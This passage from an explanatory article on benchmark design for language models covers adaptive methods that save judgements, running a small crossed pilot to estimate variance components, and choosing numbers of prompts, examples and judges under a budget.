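| PPE | 19 | 59.8% | 59.3% | 21.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 75.0% | 74.7% | 6.8% |

The adaptive method's 1.6-point loss on LMArena is about an eighth of the 12.6 points by which the full data improved on a random ranking. That may be acceptable given that the method uses only a tenth of the judgements, but less so for someone who cares about the order of close competitors.

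The method also uses a language model to predict which questions will be most informative. This helped only a little. Choosing questions this way took fewer judgements than choosing them at random in 57% to 59% of trials. Most of the reduction in judgements probably came from sorting and early stopping.

The savings would be smaller for a benchmark with an answer key, where one label is enough to score every model on a question. Skipping the comparison between X and Y saves no labels if other models will still be tested on the same question, though it can save calls. Perlitz and colleagues designed a method that saves calls on HELM. It tests a new model on 20 examples per scenario, then moves on to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all of them only if the model might belong near the top. For seven new models, its ranks were close to the full HELM ranks and took up to 200 times less computation.

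### Running a pilot before buying the labels

The best division of a budget depends on A, B and C, which a benchmark maker can estimate from a small crossed pilot. Messing recommends varying the things that will vary in actual use. In simulations with known variances, the pilot analysis always identified the most useful change to the design, but Messing warns that the advice depends on which prompts and judges the pilot includes.

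For a ranking, a pilot could work as follows:

1. Label about 30 randomly chosen examples and run all the models on them under at least five different prompts.
2. Check for prompts that cut off answers or change the task, and fix them.
3. Estimate A, B and C by analysis of variance.
4. Calculate the error and cost of each affordable combination of examples and prompts.
5. Choose the cheapest design that can separate models as close together as the user needs.

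The table shows what a pilot with ten models, 30 examples and five prompts would find on average in the worked example. The standard errors are approximate.

| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.10 | None needed | C = 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Model by example | 0.35 | (0.35 − 0.10)/5 | A = 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Model by prompt | 0.13 | (0.13 − 0.10)/30 | B = 0.001 | 0.001 |

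This pilot measures A and C well, but its estimate of B is barely distinguishable from zero. Using 20 prompts instead of five would halve the uncertainty in B. At K = $0.50, that would add $225 to the pilot's $675 cost. Labels account for $600 of the $675, and the final benchmark can reuse them.

The uncertainty matters mainly if the final benchmark uses shared prompts. With own prompts, the formula uses B only in the sum B + C, and C is 100 times larger here. Raising B from zero to 0.003 changes the best number of prompts from 8.9 to 9.1. If A is off by one standard error, the best number becomes 8.5 or 9.6, which also barely changes the plan.

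Projections can also show when to stop spending. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark scored by LLM judges, Messing projected the error in the average score for 360 designs. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the gain came from the extra judges, since prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance.

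Anand prefers to compare designs by the smallest difference between two models that a benchmark can detect, which is about 1.96 × √(2 × error). Unlike reliability, this measure doesn't require an estimate of V, the true variance between models, which is very uncertain when there are few models. With the $2,450 budget, one shared prompt on 119 examples could detect a gap of about 13 points, while nine prompts drawn separately for each of 100 examples could detect a gap of about seven.

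If the leading models are only three points apart, neither design is good enough to detect the gap. With nine prompts per example, that would take about 520 examples and cost $12,800. A benchmark maker who learns this from the pilot can raise the budget or report the leading models as tied.
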